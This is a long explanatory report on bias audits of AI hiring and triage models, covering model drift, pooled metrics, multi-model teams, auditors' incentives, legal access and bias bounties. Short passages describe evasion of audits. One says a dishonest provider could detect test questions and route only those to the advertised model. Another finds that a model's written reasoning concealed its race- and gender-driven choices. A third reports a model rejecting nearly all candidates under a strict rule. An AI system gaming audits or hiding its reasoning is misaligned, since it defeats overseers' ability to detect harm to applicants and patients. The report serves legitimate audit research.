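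Facchini argues that the whole class of models shares the bias, even though an audit result applies only to one model on one date. That fits the preference for elite universities, but it isn't a general rule. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap in OpenAI's models reversed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. Auditors therefore have good reason to test a new generation for a bias found in the previous one, but they can't reliably predict the result from the earlier finding.

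### Changed services, replaced models and short notice

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example with new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or sends requests for it to another one. No one can tell from outputs alone which has happened, so the cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown.

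The providers' own documents show both kinds of drift. OpenAI acknowledges that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect the output of an unchanged model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would not have seen the announcement. Providers tend to publish the date of a replacement, but often don't publish the date of a change to the service.

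| Company | Minimum notice before retiring a standard model | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | none stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

In both cases where Facchini could compare a provider's promised minimum notice with the actual notice, the provider gave half the minimum. OpenAI's list of retirements confirms that it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to the shutdown on 14 January 2027, and shows that GPT-5 received the full six months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for GPT-4.1.

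Facchini also found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. A provider could keep its six-month promise and still retire a model well before the end of the year for which New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit.

### Passing overall and failing for particular jobs

A result can also mislead on the day of the audit if it combines decisions that should be assessed separately. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for some positions. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains how this can happen: a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. The table illustrates her example with invented numbers.

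| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.60 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined ratio is perfect, but a Black applicant for a finance job has half the chance of a white applicant. The warehouse result does not help that applicant, and it is unfair to white applicants for warehouse work.

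Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose one employer accepts 20% of both Black and white applicants, and another accepts 60% of both. If four in five Black applicants apply to the first and four in five white applicants apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 28% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

Grouping positions into broad occupations can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pymetrics models had an impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, which just passes, yet one in six of those positions failed when tested separately. Asian applicants also faced adverse impact, in 5.3% of positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if the models for the failing positions had recommended people at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications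 from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position. This is right in principle, because people apply for particular jobs, but it leaves much smaller samples. They include positions where as few as 30 applicants reported their race. With 30 applicants in each of two groups, and about half of them recommended, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap in recommendation rates only if the gap is at least about 34 percentage points. Many positions that appear to pass have therefore hardly been tested. An audit should report the overall ratio, the ratio for each job, and a list of the jobs with too few applicants to judge.

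### Realistic detail can bring bias back

Auditors often use short, simple prompts because they are easy to control. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that show no bias on such prompts also show none in a more realistic setting. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. A model decided whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

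With simple prompts, instructions against bias kept racial and gender gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instructions, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from about 2 points to 11.

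The details interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a simple yes or no, the information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, and adding the top-10% rule brought them back. For that last test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The gaps stayed about the same when they deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases probably don't explain the direction of the bias.

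Part of the explanation may be that a slight preference changes a yes-or-no answer only when a candidate is borderline, and a stricter rule or a different employer changes which candidates are borderline. The simple test may therefore have missed some bias that was already there.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

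*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also found instructions to be a weak safeguard, because the models it tested still preferred women when told to ignore names and gender. But more context doesn't always mean more bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) studied hiring in India. When models invented names for people in various jobs, they used surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other surnames. When they compared candidates using a clear job description, they showed little or no bias on average. Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts mostly lacked the detailed job description that a real recruiter would provide.

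Even a harmless change of subject can affect the size of a measured bias. When Facchini varied the start-up's business, the direction of the elite preference held in nearly every case, but for five of the six models it was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another. GPT-4.1's fall over a whole year was smaller. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of this variation could come from timing. Still, anyone applying an audit to a new use should probably worry about differences in the prompt at least as much as the time since the audit.

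### When several models decide together

Some developers now build teams of models that discuss a case before giving one answer, in the hope that the members will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested how such teams handle a bias that all their members share. They took 120 real emergency-department cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers.

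Wang and colleagues used five models and four layouts. In one layout, every member could read every other member's answers. In the others, members communicated around a ring, along a chain or through a central hub. The main outcome was the triage level, a score from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent.

Each of the 20 teams rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the white version on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. The average gaps are small because most decisions didn't change. When models answered alone, changing the patient's race altered the triage level in 6 to 11% of readings, usually towards more urgent care for the Black patient.

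Every model had at least one layout in which the gap was at least as large after the discussion as before it. Wang and colleagues describe this as amplification, but the gap averaged over the 20 teams was 0.044 both before and after the discussion. The starting gaps for teams of Mistral models ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the layouts, and this variation must be chance because the members had not yet communicated. The experiment is good evidence that discussion doesn't remove a shared bias, but much weaker evidence that any particular layout makes the bias worse.

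Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care for Black patients can do harm, though some readers may see it as harmless or as a correction for past neglect. They note that emergency departments have limited capacity, and that unnecessary tests and admissions can harm the patients who receive them. The models were about equally accurate for both groups, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

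Attempts to fix the final step failed. Instructing it to be fair or removing every mention of race from its input changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. Before that step, the members had already turned the difference into ordinary-looking triage levels and test orders. Asking each member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they showed each member a version of the case that gave the patient a different race. This reduced the gap between members by 67 to 94% in the layout where everyone could read everyone else's answers. Removing the patient's race before any member sees the case is simpler. It closes the gap by design, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. But it won't be enough when other details in the record suggest the patient's race. The mixed team is more interesting for those records, although the experiment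 did not test it on them.

"Disparity laundering" means that a shared bias comes out looking like a neutral consensus. Wang and colleagues warn that a team of models can be unsafe even if each model passes a separate audit. Their experiment doesn't quite show this for race, because an audit of any of the five models alone would have found a bias in the same direction. Their results for sex are a better example. In teams with a central hub, a preference for ordering scans for men appeared during the discussion, although the models had shown none when tested alone. But the preference was gone by the final decision, so it would not have affected these patients.

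### What it costs to keep a result current

Facchini proposes that organisations repeat an audit when a provider announces a retirement, redirects a model or changes its technical identifier. This makes more sense than waiting for a fixed date, and the computing can be cheap. Facchini gives no costs, but 5,400 calls with 250-token prompts and 10-token answers would cost roughly $5 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Audits with full résumés, or with models that generate long reasoning, cost more. Most of the expense is probably staff time to update the test, interpret the results and decide what to do about them.

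A model change can trigger a new audit only if someone notices it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes. The method is to send a model the single letter "x" repeatedly and record the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens of its reply. A statistical test then checks whether those probabilities have shifted more than they usually fluctuate. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

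Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months. They detected about 2.2 changes a year for each model hosted by the company Fireworks and 0.8 for each hosted by Chutes. At those rates, repeating a small audit after every change looks practical.

The method requires probabilities, and only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using outputs alone. An alarm shows only that something changed, which could be the hardware, so the auditor must still test whether the bias changed.

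Facchini also proposes that every response carry a record of the exact model version that produced it. Storing this record costs a customer very little, and it would have settled some doubts about Facchini's own 2025 data, which lack one. But a model's name is not enough. The elite preference of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from a d of 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same recorded name. Facchini can't say whether Anthropic changed something or the model simply varies that much between runs. A useful record would also need to identify the settings and filters around the model.

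Providers may dislike this, because it would expose unannounced changes such as a switch to a cheaper, compressed version. A record is also only as reliable as the provider that writes it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the model it advertises.

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where nobody else can change it. It has to pay for the hardware and staff, and may have to accept a weaker model. The unchanged model also keeps its biases. Karvonen and Marks offer a partial remedy. They found the patterns in a model's activations that distinguish race and gender, and set them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in their realistic tests, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to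 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot use it.

The whole system still needs its own test, with the real prompts, filters and team of models in place. The method is an ordinary correspondence experiment, but it costs more because each decision takes more model calls. In the triage experiment, five members answering three times and one final step make about 16 calls per decision. Comparing two versions of 120 cases, with three repeats, takes about 11,500 calls for a single team, which a hospital or an employer can still afford. Access is the harder problem for outsiders, who can usually buy the underlying model but not test the system that a particular hospital or employer has built around it.

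## Why do researchers audit, and what stands in their way?

Uninvited auditors choose what to test, so their rewards largely determine which systems are examined. Academics need publications, which bring jobs and grants whether or not the audited company reads them. Journalists need stories, and campaigners want a law changed or a system withdrawn. Bias bounties offer prize money, and paid auditors want to keep their clients.

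### Who audits, and what follows

Birhane and colleagues took their 341 academic papers from computing conferences. They then examined selected organisations outside academia, including two newsrooms, six campaign groups, three law firms, three consultancies and two government bodies. They looked for any consequence, from media coverage to the abolition of a system. The table gives examples from their survey.

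| Auditor | Main aim | Something that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Publication | Companies improved their face-analysis products after Gender Shades |
| Journalists | Public accountability | Facebook agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements |
| Campaign groups | Legal and policy change | A court stopped an algorithm's welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
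| Non-profit lawyers | Winning cases for people harmed | The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications |
| Regulators | Compliance with the law | The UK's data regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |

Birhane and colleagues conclude from their survey that journalists' audits had the most impact, while the impact of academic audits was often unclear. They don't give a success rate for either. The comparison also favours journalists, because it sets ProPublica and The Markup, two of the best-known newsrooms in this field, against hundreds of conference papers, most of which had little chance of making news. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and the newest papers in the survey dated from 2022. The survey shows that some journalistic audits have had large effects, but not that a typical one achieves more than a typical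 academic audit.

They explain the difference by saying that academic auditors rarely make demands based on their findings, whereas journalists and campaigners name a company and say what it should change. Among academic audits of products and models, 32.5% of abstracts mention bias and 14% mention accountability. For dataset audits, the figures are 39.1% and 9%. Counting words is a crude measure, since a paper can hold a company to account without using the term, but the pattern is consistent with a profession that rewards publication.

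Many prominent academic papers have co-authors at large technology companies and examine those companies' systems. Birhane and colleagues found that such papers rarely call for wider change. Working with a company can still get results. One such collaboration may have contributed to Google's tighter limits on the data Android apps can access.

### How rewards shape the choice of target

The evidence is strongest for the claim that auditors favour open systems. Convenience explains this preference at least as well as ambition does. Dataset auditors study public collections such as LAION because companies keep their own training data secret. Product auditors sometimes do the same. To examine Proctorio's exam-monitoring software, one team tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on.

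Auditors also have good reasons to prefer famous products. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that researchers like to test systems with millions of users because any flaw poses an immediate risk. A finding about a famous company also attracts more press coverage, and Birhane and colleagues think such coverage makes a response more likely. But the number of users is a poor guide to how much a system can harm each of them. A little-known tool that ranks job applicants can affect an applicant's life more than a popular chatbot can, and the applicant may not know it exists.

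The claim that researchers neglect re-audits rests mostly on argument. Birhane and colleagues sorted papers by what the papers examined, and did not separate first audits from repeats. Still, conferences and newspapers favor new findings, and an auditor who finds the same gap a year later has little new to report, though a company choosing a model today needs the repeat audit more than the original. The computing for a small re-audit can cost only a few dollars, so the lack of reward is probably a bigger obstacle than the expense.

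There is a similar problem with null results. There is more argument than evidence about how it affects audits, but the damage could be large. Suppose 100 teams each audit a different system, and 20 of the systems have a real gap. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, the teams will on average detect 16 of the real gaps and raise 4 false alarms among the 80 fair systems. If only the teams that found a gap publish, readers will see 20 audits that all report bias, even though 4 of those reports are wrong and 80 of the 100 systems are fair. Conferences could prevent this by accepting audits based on their design, before anyone knows the results.

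Longpre and colleagues write that researchers also have an incentive to choose milder tests, for example of text instead of more provocative images, in case the company or other researchers react badly. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so some researchers do have this worry, but it's unclear how common it is.

### Can breaking a website's rules be a crime?

Online correspondence experiments often need false accounts, which many websites forbid in their terms of service. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. For years, researchers did not know whether breaking a website's terms violated this law.

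In June 2016 four academics and a journalism non-profit sued the US government over the law. One of the academics, Christian Sandvig, had warned of this risk in his 2014 paper on auditing online platforms. Two others, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, planned to test hiring websites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They would post profiles of invented job seekers and advertisements for invented jobs, all labelled as fake, and check whether race, gender or age affected how the websites ranked the candidates.

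The government argued that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution. But a senior Justice Department official, who had said he did not expect such a case, testified that one was not impossible. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that such terms are long and change often, so they give people too little warning of what is criminal, and that enforcing them through criminal law would risk turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". On this reading, people access a computer without authorisation only when they bypass a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password. Someone who opens an account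 under an invented name and logs in with its password has not bypassed that barrier.

The ruling left several risks in place. Bates noted that breaking the terms could still have civil consequences. He did not decide whether an auditor may pass a website's checks with false or borrowed business details, as Wilson had once done on the jobs site CareerBuilder. He also dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the Constitution protects this kind of research. In ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the plaintiffs' lawyers call the ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion".

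Later developments have made prosecution less likely. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, though it left open whether a contract or policy can ever define the limits of access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It added that creating fake accounts on hiring websites in breach of their rules was not enough on its own to justify charges. The department can withdraw this policy, and Bates had already declined to treat its earlier guidance as protection. Still, most American auditors now seem more likely to face a lawsuit or a closed account than prison.

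### How Facebook shut out the NYU researchers

A company can stop an audit without going to court by closing the accounts the auditor depends on. On 3 August 2021 Facebook cut off the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising. Its researchers had built Ad Observer, a browser extension that recorded the ads its users saw on Facebook and YouTube. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the extension looked only inside each ad's frame and did not collect comments or other details about users.

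Facebook said that the project had collected data by unauthorised means, in breach of its terms, and that the company had acted to protect people's privacy (quoted in Washington Square News, *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers*, 2021). It also said it had spent months trying to offer three of the researchers the data they wanted in a way that protected privacy (Carroll, *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, 2021). Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages after they refused to stop using the extension.

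Facebook had some reason to be wary of academics who collect data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app gathered information about millions of people who never installed it, and the company later accepted a stricter privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook said it had cut off the NYU researchers in line with its privacy programme under that order.

The FTC rejected this within two days. Samuel Levine, who led its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He noted that Facebook had since acknowledged its suggestion was inaccurate, and he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. A US Senate (2021) letter sent the next day asked Facebook which part of the order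 had required the ban.

Facebook's privacy argument was weak if the extension collected only what ITPro describes, because the people who installed it had chosen to share what they saw. The company had a stronger argument that the researchers had broken its terms. Bias auditors also collect data from volunteers. The Markup, for example, recruited people to share data from their Facebook feeds for its investigation of discriminatory advertising. A platform that can ban this kind of research can decide whether outsiders measure who sees which advertisements.

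### Safe harbours for testing AI models

Developers of language models have even more control over auditors than social media companies do. Longpre and colleagues point out that people usually need an account to use a leading model and that, unlike many social media posts, its answers are not public. Leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

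An account suspension can end a researcher's other work as well as the study that prompted it, because researchers often need the same account for both. Other researchers may then delay a test until they see what happens to the first person who tries it. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who shared their findings only with close contacts because they were unsure what they could publish.

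The risk depends on the kind of bias audit. An auditor who sends a model ordinary résumés under different names is unlikely to look like an attacker, but one who tries to make a model produce slurs or degrading images may be violating the company's usage policy.

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension. With only the legal promise, a company could still suspend an auditor's account before the test was finished.

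Someone with bad intentions could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, so that companies would not choose their own critics. This would probably suit academics better than freelance journalists or researchers without an institution. Their alternative is a transparent appeals process for anyone who loses an account during research. This protects a wider group and places little burden on companies, but an auditor could still lose weeks waiting for a decision.

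Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent access, because companies may favour researchers who share their values or already know their staff. They report a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, but give no admission figures. Companies can choose to give more access, as pymetrics did with its hiring records, but researchers then depend on their goodwill.

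In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers extended the idea to reporting flaws. They proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. The shared system would help bias auditors most when several companies build products on the same model. A useful report of bias would need to include the prompts, the number of cases and the size of the gap between groups, because a single offensive answer is weak evidence of how a model treats a group.

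### A legal right to data in the European Union

Researchers can lose access to data when it depends on a platform's goodwill. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. In the European Union, by contrast, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers.

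| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public | Not public |
| Who can use it | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers affiliated with a research institution |
| Who handles the request | The platform | National regulators |

According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), researchers using either route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only the data they need. Their research must also concern "systemic risks", which include discrimination, so a bias audit can qualify.

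The route to public data opened first. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the route's first year. By May 2026, the Commission had enforced platforms' duty to provide this data by opening several proceedings, accepting commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and issuing its first non-compliance decision and fine, against X.

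Non-public data, which might include how a platform profiles its users or the results of its experiments with new features, could be far more valuable to an auditor. Regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that they had received 49 by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and that some concerned AI features.

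It is doubtful whether anyone had received such data by September 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had not yet approved any application. But twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. Perhaps AlgorithmWatch had applied but had no data yet. Weller's account seems more reliable because it is later and covers all the applications.

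Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* calculates that the process, as designed, can take up to 175 working days, or close to nine months, with an answer on the application itself due within four months. Regulators had all 49 applications by 19 May, so on that timetable most should have had an answer by the time Weller spoke. Weller's description suggests that the delay arises partly because regulators send questions back to researchers several times before they consider approving a request.

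Researchers must also write a data management plan, assess the risks to privacy and meet international security standards. They must apply separately for each platform, and the Irish regulator decides most cases because most of the platforms are based in Ireland. Platforms argued for strict controls, saying that their data is sensitive and researchers might handle it carelessly. That concern is legitimate, but Weller noted that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

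Article 40 will soon cover part of ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so auditors could not yet rely on them in late 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is unclear how far the duties will apply to chats that do not search the web. The right to public data may help little, since most chatbot conversations are private. Auditors who want to know how ChatGPT treats different groups in real use will probably need the slower route.

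The law also doesn't cover many systems that bias auditors care about, such as hiring tools and courts' risk scores, which rarely have 45 million users however much they affect the people they assess. Outside the EU, a British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Auditors don't have to live in the EU to apply under Article 40, so British and American researchers can use it too.

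### Public money and US federal policy

Auditors need funding as well as legal access, and the US government has become a less reliable source of funding. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, announced that it had ended grants that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It said that the research it supports should not favour some groups at the expense of others. It is unclear how many bias audits lost money, because grants in these categories also paid for other work.

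Two documents from July 2025 changed what the US government wants from AI developers. The White House's AI Action Plan called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. An executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order says developers have distorted facts to improve the representation of some groups, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

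An earlier order, from April 2025, aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the grounds that it pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the federal hiring guidelines uses the same reasoning. Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that some processes shut out a group for no good reason, and that these processes can be found only by comparing results.

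The administration is right that a gap between groups does not prove discrimination, and that carelessly correcting one gap can create another. These are reasons to audit more carefully rather than to stop. A government that objects to preferences for Black or female candidates needs bias audits to find them. Several correspondence experiments have found language models favouring such candidates, and American law prohibits unequal treatment by race or sex whichever group benefits.

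## Do bias bounties and crowd audits work?

A bias bounty pays outsiders for demonstrating bias in an AI system, through a contest or a standing programme. A crowd audit collects tests or judgements from many ordinary people. Both can find problems that a company's own staff missed, but there is hardly any evidence that a bounty has led a developer to change a model. In the best-known case, Twitter's 2021 contest, the company had begun retiring the model before the contest opened.

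### What bias bounties borrow from security

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. Google, the US Department of Defense, Starbucks and hundreds of other organisations run these "bug bounties", according to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. More severe flaws earn more money, and the finder usually has to keep a flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. Two articles in 2018 proposed similar bounties for bias. Bounties give auditors permission to test a system, which uninvited auditors lack, and a reward other than publication.

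Bias bounties are only partly comparable to security bug bounties. Kyra Yee, a research engineer at Twitter, points out in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that a hacker either can or can't get into a system, whereas people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. A security report can list steps to reproduce the flaw, but bias is usually a difference between averages, so the finder has to show a pattern across many cases. Bias can also be harder to fix. Kucenko, Dennler and He note in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) that a bounty might reveal that a company needs to start again with a new dataset or withdraw the model.

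Companies also have less reason to pay for reports of bias than for reports of security flaws. *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* (Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch) puts the average reward for a security flaw at over $10,000. Customers care about security, and companies have a legal duty to disclose data breaches. The people a biased system harms are often not the company's customers, and regulators rarely have the staff to detect the harm.

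### Twitter's users found the problem first

In January 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop pictures for previews. The model predicted which point in a picture would most attract a viewer's eye, and Twitter centred the crop there. Its developers had trained it on eye-tracking data, which records where people look in an image.

This design can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. If the model gives one face a score of 0.51 and another 0.49, the crop will always centre on the first. Twitter's researchers call this argmax bias, and it means fixing the training data might not be enough.

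In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, tweeted that Twitter's automatic image cropping tool favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Over the following weekend, other users tested it with photographs of people of different races, genders and ages. One user showed that the tool repeatedly cut Barack Obama out of a picture that also contained a white politician. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias, but promised more testing and less automatic cropping. Its ethics team then investigated for four months and found that the model tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people.

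Twitter published these results in May 2021 and began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile app's main feed, but was still working on the same change for its website. The most important change to the product therefore came about ten weeks before the contest, after unpaid users had complained.

The Twitter users' tests were not controlled experiments, and people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. But the users found a problem that Twitter's earlier tests had missed, and the company's later analysis confirmed it. This seems to me better evidence for crowd audits than anything the contest produced.

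### One week and $7,000

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, got the idea for a bounty at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Her team had about four weeks to organise one for the 2021 conference. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, could enter between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Entrants received the model and the cropping code. They could build on Twitter's published analysis but had to add something substantially new. They submitted a written argument and code that reproduced the harm.

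A few hours before the deadline, only eight entries had arrived, but the final total was more than 30. Staff had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before a panel of four judges, including Twitter's head of security, chose the winners.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair in group photographs, and cropping also marginalised disabled people |
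| Third | $500 | It preferred English to Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Adding a simple border around an image avoids the crop |

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize with a tool that altered a face to raise the model's score. His method resembles a correspondence experiment because it compares versions of the same face, but the tool could alter several traits at once. The last prize went to a way of defeating the crop rather than to evidence of bias against a group.

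The contest was a bargain for Twitter. Kendra Clarke of its ethics team said that finding all these biases would have taken the team a year. Kayser-Bril compares the $7,000 in prizes to about two weeks of a software engineer's pay. About 25 entrants received nothing, and the Algorithmic Justice League pointed out that the users who had raised the problem in 2020 weren't paid either.

The contest was also safe for Twitter, because it covered a fairly minor algorithm that the company had already criticised in public. Anyone could test the crop by posting pictures, and researchers studied such systems without a bounty. For example, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* examined cropping by Twitter, Google and Apple. Kayser-Bril argues that opening the algorithms that rank posts or choose who sees an advertisement would have exposed much more.

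Twitter said in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that it would use the scoring rubric in its own risk assessments. It repeated that it was already moving away from this kind of cropping, but described no change to the model that resulted from an entry. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

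### Should a harm score more if it affects more people?

Chowdhury said the hardest task was writing the rubric, which gave each entry points based on the type of harm. Denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to a person's reputation, mental health or finances. Harms that arose from ordinary pictures earned more than those that required a doctored image. The judges then multiplied the points by factors that included the severity of the harm, the number of users affected, the quality of the evidence and the creativity of the method. An entry could also gain points by measuring harm across several aspects of identity.

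Sasha Costanza-Chock, research director at the Algorithmic Justice League, praised much of this but objected to giving extra points to biases that affected more people. Small groups can suffer the worst harms, and Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rule would discourage researchers from working on bias against trans people. If points rose in direct proportion to the number affected, a bias against 1% of users would have to be 50 times as severe as a bias against half of them to earn the same score. Twitter's rubric also rewarded severity and other qualities, so the rule may have put work on small groups at less of a disadvantage than this, but it is hard to tell because Twitter did not publish the winners' scores.

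Ranking problems by how many people they affect makes much more sense when a company is deciding what to fix first than in a contest meant to find problems it has overlooked. Staff are more likely to have noticed a problem that affects half their users. Bias against a small group is also often harder to demonstrate. A contest could score the severity of harm to each person and let the company consider the number of people affected later, or it could reserve a prize for work on small groups.

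The organisers weren't fully satisfied with the rubric's results. Some ethics team members felt strongly about entries that had not scored high enough to win, so the team added honourable mentions for important findings at the last minute.

### Larger prizes, but few models tested

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, all in the United States.

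| Programme | Year | Prize money | What entrants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | $7,000 | Looked for harms in a cropping model |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | $16,000 | Built a model to label skin tone, gender and age in computer-generated faces |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $24,000 | Looked for biased answers from an open-source language model |
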